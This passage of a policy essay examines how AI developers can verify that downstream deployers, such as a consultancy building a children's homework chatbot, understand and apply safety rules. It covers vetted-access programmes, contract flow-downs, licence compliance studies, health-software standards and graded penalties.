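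Usage limits do the same for a single feature. The developer could block photographs from the consultancy's account until the filter catches a test phrase in a photograph. A firm can evade both measures by splitting its traffic among several accounts or by declaring that its product is for adults, so the developer has to compare accounts and look at the product's website.

Price incentives work best on medium-sized and large customers. A 5% discount for passing a test saves €100 a month for a consultancy that spends €2,000 a month on the model, which would soon cover half a day of Ferreira's time. A hobbyist who spends €20 a month saves only €1. A discount also gives customers a reason to cheat, so the developer should tie it to something hard to fake, such as a demonstration on the firm's own product.

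Withholding support is riskier. A developer could offer faster replies or early access to new models to firms whose engineers have shown that they understand the guidelines. But if it refused to answer safety questions from an engineer who failed the test, it would deny help to the person most likely to need it.

Partner listings reward firms for how many certified staff they have, as Anthropic's tiers do. A developer could list products instead. An entry might read "homework-help chatbot, release 1.3, filter checked on 4 December", and the developer would remove it if release 1.4 came out without a check. Schools would learn more from that entry than from a count of certified staff. But the developer would have to repeat the check for every release, and a school might still read the entry as a guarantee.

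The last way to influence these deployers is to offer legal indemnity, a promise to cover their legal losses. Microsoft promises to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI products. When it extended this Customer Copyright Commitment to its Azure OpenAI Service in late 2023, customers who built their own applications had to meet certain conditions to be covered, including instructing the model to avoid infringing copyright, testing the application for copied material, and keeping the test report to show Microsoft if anyone sued.

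The arrangement gives customers a reason to keep good records, and Microsoft does not have to inspect anyone until there is a claim. A developer could offer the consultancy similar cover for claims over harmful content, on condition that it tested its filter and kept the results. For a children's product, though, a claim would come only after a child had been harmed, so the developer should ask for the report before launch. The report would show that somebody ran the tests, but it would be weaker evidence that Ferreira knew why they were needed.

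### What a vetted-access scheme checks

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) shows that a developer can vet customers if it chooses to. Claude's safeguards block some legitimate security work because code that demonstrates a flaw in a system can also help someone attack it. Anthropic blocks less of this work for professionals it has approved.

The programme has three tiers. For the lowest, Defense Access, an organisation must verify its identity, describe its security work and accept the terms. It must also attest that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. Stricter versions of both controls apply from 15 December 2026. Red Team Access is for teams that attack systems with the owner's permission. It allows up to 75 users and requires proof that the team does this work, along with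 more controls, including background checks. For Specialized Access, which covers targets such as power grids, Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together.

These application requirements check identity, purpose and professional standing, but none tests whether anyone understands Anthropic's rules. The closest is a professional certificate. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof needs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and an in-house team can offer such certificates in place of published work or a redacted test report. To earn one, a tester has to show skill at breaking into systems, but doesn't have to know which break-ins Anthropic forbids.

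Anthropic checks the security controls as well as taking the applicant's word for them. A workspace in its developer console stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. If an organisation in one of the two higher tiers exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Customers must also normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse.

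The rules on serving clients would matter most to a firm like the consultancy. Approval covers only the applicant's own systems, so a firm that wants to use the programme for customers must apply again for each service, explain who operates the model and what customers receive, and name a company officer who signs off. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. If it ran a similar scheme for children's products, the homework chatbot would be excluded on the same grounds, because pupils can type whatever they like.

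OpenAI has a comparable programme. Its application page, *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber* (in Romanian, with the contract in English), makes applicants warrant that their answers are true. A false answer, or a failure to report a change, is a material breach. Customers may not share the access, must compensate OpenAI for third parties' claims if someone misuses it, and lose the usual cap on their liability. OpenAI may also demand "additional documentation or assurances" at any time. That wording is broad enough to cover a comprehension test, though the contract does not mention one. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists identity, risk and intended use among the factors that decide a request.

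It is reasonable for both companies to leave out a knowledge test, because their schemes are meant mainly to keep out attackers, and a skilled attacker would pass. In children's products, the more likely danger is a well-meaning firm that has misunderstood something, and a developer would learn more by asking that firm a few questions about filters than by checking a passport.

### Duties passed down by contract

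The developer cannot make the school-services company promise anything, but it can require the consultancy to obtain promises from the company, using what lawyers call a flow-down clause. For the chatbot, the consultancy's contract with the company would have to require that support staff leave the age check on, that complaints about sexual or violent content reach the safety contact the same day, and that the company allow test calls.

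EU data protection law already uses this method. A firm that processes personal data for someone else must impose the same duties on its subcontractors, and it remains liable if they fail to meet them. English law also lets two companies give a third the right to enforce a term of their contract, so the consultancy and the school-services company could agree that the developer may enforce the age-check clause.

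A developer can have the right to enforce a duty without knowing whether anyone understands it. Suppose that 80% of the time the consultancy gives the support staff the pass-or-fail check from the start of the discussion, which has a likelihood ratio of 3, and reports the true result, and that the other 20% of the time it reports a pass without testing anyone. The developer would then hear of a pass for 92% of workers who understand the rule (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2) and 44% of those who do not (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2), so the likelihood ratio falls to about 2.1. If the report also goes through a reseller that is just as unreliable, the ratio falls to about 1.7.

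| Who reports the pass | Likelihood ratio | 50% rises to |
|---|---|---|
| The tester, directly | 3.0 | 75% |
| The consultancy | 2.1 | 68% |
| A reseller, repeating the consultancy | 1.7 | 63% |

The developer can avoid some of this loss by asking for workers' written answers instead of a summary. An answer to "A school wants the age check off. What do you do?" stays the same after two companies have forwarded it, unless one of them edits it.

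A developer can get a reseller to collect information about customers. AWS resells models from many developers through Amazon Bedrock, and it says Anthropic requires first-time customers to submit details of their use case before they can run Anthropic's models. In an AWS programming example, the form has fields for the company's name, website, industry, intended users and what it plans to do.

The "intended users" question is useful because a consultancy answering honestly would have to write "pupils aged 10 to 13". But AWS grants access immediately after a successful submission, so no person can read the answer first. One form submitted from an organisation's main account also covers its other accounts. If a large education company's IT department filled it in two years ago for an internal search tool, the team that now builds a chatbot for children may never see it. Customers who reach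 Anthropic models through one particular Bedrock connection do not have to submit the form. A completed form is therefore fair evidence of what somebody once planned, but almost no evidence that the builders have read Anthropic's rules for products that serve minors.

The developer may also see less of what happens afterwards. In October 2026 Anthropic explained that Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so the company restricted its cybersecurity programme there to customers with special data arrangements. The choice of reseller can thus determine which deployment checks are possible.

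### Open weights

Many open-weight models sit behind a click-to-accept page. On Hugging Face, a developer can require visitors to log in, share their username and email address, fill in extra fields and accept the terms before they download the model. The developer can admit everyone automatically or approve each person by hand. It could also add a question about content filters, which would at least make some people think about them.

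The gate controls downloads from only one page. An engineer who has passed through it can compress the model to run on cheaper computers, retrain it on school textbooks, and post the result under a new name. The next person may download that version without logging in or accepting any terms, and the original developer will have a record of only the first engineer.

Some licences try to solve this by requiring people to pass on the terms with the model. Google's Gemma licence, as quoted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), obliges anyone who passes on the model or a modified version to include a copy of the agreement, which also restricts sexually explicit uses. But the study, which covers about two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tend to change from restrictive to permissive as people build new models from old ones, even where this might break the original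 terms.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed licences one step further, into applications. They searched public code on GitHub for popular models and used software to confirm that each project loaded the model and did not merely mention it. They judged that 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a project violated the model's licence. The worst results were for licences written specially for AI, which often restrict how people may use the model. Only 0.4% of the projects that used such models kept the same kind of licence.

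The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the definition of a violation. When the researchers applied two older sets of compatibility rules to the same stage, they got 3.2% and 1.1%. The older rules were written for ordinary software and largely don't cover the special terms of AI licences, so the higher figure may be closer to the truth. But many projects contain only code that fetches the model from its original page. A programmer can reasonably put a permissive licence on that code without claiming to relicense the model, and whoever runs it may still have to accept the model's terms. The study also measures the content of licence files, not the quality of safeguards, so a project with the wrong file could still have excellent safeguards.

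It is still useful evidence about understanding. The researchers' tool could find a licence that would have satisfied everyone in 86.4% of the conflicts, so most of these programmers did not face a hard choice. They had probably either not read the model's licence or not realised that it placed any obligations on them.

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow nearly any use, but people who redistribute the work have to keep the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that looked at this simpler duty, found that only 5.75% of applications kept the copyright notice of a model that had supplied both the notice and the licence text. Programmers can write licence files, since 74.2% of the applications had complete ones for their own code. The fault often begins upstream, too, as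 95.8% of the permissively licensed models lacked the full licence text. If people lose a copyright notice this easily, a developer should not expect a page of child-safety guidance to reach the third or fourth person who handles the model.

Even terms that reach deployers unchanged may not bind them. Chae and colleagues point out that US courts are sceptical of terms that users could reach only through a link. They also note that model weights may not qualify for copyright, which most open licences rely on. Apache 2.0 also grants such broad rights that it leaves little room for a separate usage policy. Of the 500 most-downloaded models they studied, 61.4% had permissive licences.

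A developer that releases open weights therefore has to do most of its work before the release. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, though users can undo some of that training. It can also put the few most important rules in the same folder as the weights, and test the instructions on sample readers without needing cooperation from anyone who later downloads the weights.

### Authority from law, buyers and insurers

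Two sets of health rules show how the law can fill the gap, and where it fails to. The first covers AI that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Clinic staff photograph the patient's retina, and the software checks the photographs for signs of disease. If the photographs are poor, the result may be unreliable however good the software is.

US rules therefore make training a condition of selling the device. eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* requires the maker to provide a training programme on how to take and process good images, and to supply tests with users of how the programme affects their performance. The instructions must also explain how training affects the device's results. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* lists diabetic retinopathy devices from AEYE Health, Digital Diagnostics and Eyenuk under this rule.

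This goes further than Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires no such tests. However, the US rule applies to the maker, which has to show that the training works on a sample of users but does not have to test the staff of every clinic that buys the device. An equivalent rule for chatbots would require the developer to show that its course changes what engineers do, but not that Ferreira had taken it.

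In England's National Health Service (NHS), the DCB0129 standard covers manufacturers of health software, and its companion DCB0160 places duties on the organisations that deploy it. Each hospital trust has to assess the software's risks in its own setting, even if 50 other trusts have already assessed the same product. A clinical safety officer must oversee the work, and NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* specifies a senior clinician with current professional registration and sufficient training in clinical risk. DCB0160 therefore requires each deployer to have a named, competent person, which AI developers rarely get from deployers.

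NHS organisations' compliance with clinical safety standards for digital health technology is poor. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025 for *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, and 204 replied. Among the deployments with usable data, 17.3% had documents for both clinical safety standards and 70.1% had none for either. Sixteen organisations said they had assessed none of their products.

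Missing documents do not prove that the software is dangerous or that nobody thought about its risks. The hospital trusts also seem to have counted products differently, since some reported three and one reported 1,115. But some trusts could not say what software they were running, which is a bad sign in itself.

When the same researchers later looked for reasons, they found poor understanding of the standards, weak oversight, and safety officers who did the job on top of other duties, BMJ Group reports. Some organisations had refused the request on grounds such as crime prevention, which the researchers took as a sign that those organisations did not know what clinical safety meant. Organisations had, on average, the equivalent of about one full-time safety officer for 83 products, so that officer would have less than three working days a year for each product.

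Enforcement is weak as well. Oskrochi and colleagues describe the standards as legal requirements, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that organisations currently need only "have regard to" them. Newer legislation allows future versions to require compliance and to bind IT suppliers too. No central body monitors compliance, and the focus groups that NHS England consulted wanted better tracking and clearer consequences. NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date of a consultation on revising both standards. In the fentanyl programme, a pharmacy's computer could block a prescription when a form was missing. No similar block stops a hospital from switching on unassessed software, and adding one might help.

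Buyers can create such a stopping point. A school is the only party the school-services company has to please, so it could refuse to sign until the company names the person responsible for the age check and lets the developer's tester call the support desk. One school has little bargaining power, but a purchasing group buying for 300 schools could write both conditions into every contract.

An insurer can do something similar by refusing or cancelling cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to rescind a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The firm had attested that it used multi-factor authentication, but after a ransomware attack Travelers alleged that the firm had used it only on its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer that covered the school-services company could ask who may switch off the age check, and the company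 might lose its cover if it answered falsely. As with Microsoft's indemnity, though, insurers often discover a false answer only after the damage.

### After a failed check

A graded response lets the developer match the penalty to the danger. Suppose a tester sends the chatbot a photograph of a phrase that the filter should block, and the chatbot answers it. If the developer closed the account immediately, 5,000 pupils would lose their homework help because of one faulty feature, and other firms would learn to hide their mistakes.

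| Step | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The gap is small and no child is at immediate risk | Tells Ferreira exactly which test failed, and allows 14 days for a fix |
| Restrict | Children could see harmful content now, or the 14 days have passed | Blocks photographs from the account and leaves typed questions running |
| Suspend | The consultancy lied, or no restriction would contain the danger | Stops all access, and warns the schools |
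| Restore | The consultancy has fixed the fault and explained it | Retests by a different route, then reopens access in stages |

The photograph belongs in the second row because a pupil could send one today. The developer should act first and discuss the cause afterwards. It should also give the consultancy a way to dispute the result, since testers and automated checkers make mistakes.

The conditions for restoring the consultancy's full access should depend on why the check failed. If Ferreira misunderstood the rule, she should explain it correctly and show the repaired filter. If her director overruled her, the director should agree in writing that she can hold a release. The developer should not accept vague assurances of a rigorous review, such as those FoloToy gave when its bear went back on sale.

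These steps work only when the developer controls access. When the customer comes through a reseller, the developer may have to ask the reseller to act, and should agree in advance how quickly the reseller will do so. If a deployer runs open weights, the developer can publish a warning, refuse support or complain to the shop that sells the product, but none of these will stop the model from running.

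### The dispute over stricter gates

Developers could demand much more of deployers than they do, and PIRG's sign-up test supports doing so. Four of the five companies in it asked a self-described AI toy maker nothing about children. A firm that cannot answer three questions about content filters is not ready to sell an AI toy, and it would either learn something from a test or be delayed by it. The developer is also often the only party able to question every firm that builds on its model.

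The cost would weigh most heavily on small firms. If the declaration, the test and the product check take 40 hours at €60 an hour, the consultancy spends €2,400. That is 12% of the price of a €20,000 chatbot, but about 0.2% of a €1 million contract. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, raise a similar concern about regulating firms that modify other companies' models. Such firms are numerous and varied, and rules can burden the smaller ones disproportionately. They also warn that developers held responsible for what others do with their models may become too restrictive. Their paper covers regulation and leaves out firms that use a model unmodified, but private requirements could have the same effects.

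Williams and colleagues nonetheless expect that some rules for the original developers will be necessary, with duties for downstream firms only where those firms could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. A developer could follow the same principle by testing only deployers whose products serve children or carry comparable risks, which would exempt a firm building a tool to sort invoices.

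A harder objection is that careless firms will choose another supplier. Suppose a refused firm would cause twice as many harmful incidents on a rival's less protected model as on this one. If more than half of the refused firms switch, the gate increases total harm. In general, the gate reduces harm only if the share of refused firms that switch, multiplied by the ratio of the incident rate on the rival's model to the rate on this one, is less than 1. Nobody seems to have measured either number for AI deployers. The calculation also leaves out firms that stay and improve, which are the best reason to offer help and a second attempt after a failure. Because open-weight models are easy to download, no single developer can stop a determined firm from deploying AI. The objection is therefore weakest where a law or a large buyer imposes the same requirements whichever model a firm picks.

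Developers may also worry that what they learn from checking could be used against them in court. If the developer's records show that it gave Ferreira full access even though she failed the question about photographs, a lawyer for an injured child would want to show those records to a court. US law can hold people liable for supplying something to a person they know is likely to use it dangerously. Courts developed that rule for things like cars and guns, and it is uncertain how far it extends to access to an AI model. A cautious lawyer might still advise the developer not to ask deployers such questions.

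Ignorance is not a reliable defence. A court may ask what a reasonable supplier would have found out, and after several years of published toy tests a developer could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. The greater legal risk probably comes from collecting bad results and doing nothing about them. A developer that sets its graded responses in advance, and follows them, can show what it did when it learned that the filter ignored photographs. Legislators could reduce the remaining fear of liability by protecting firms that promptly act on problems found through their own checks.
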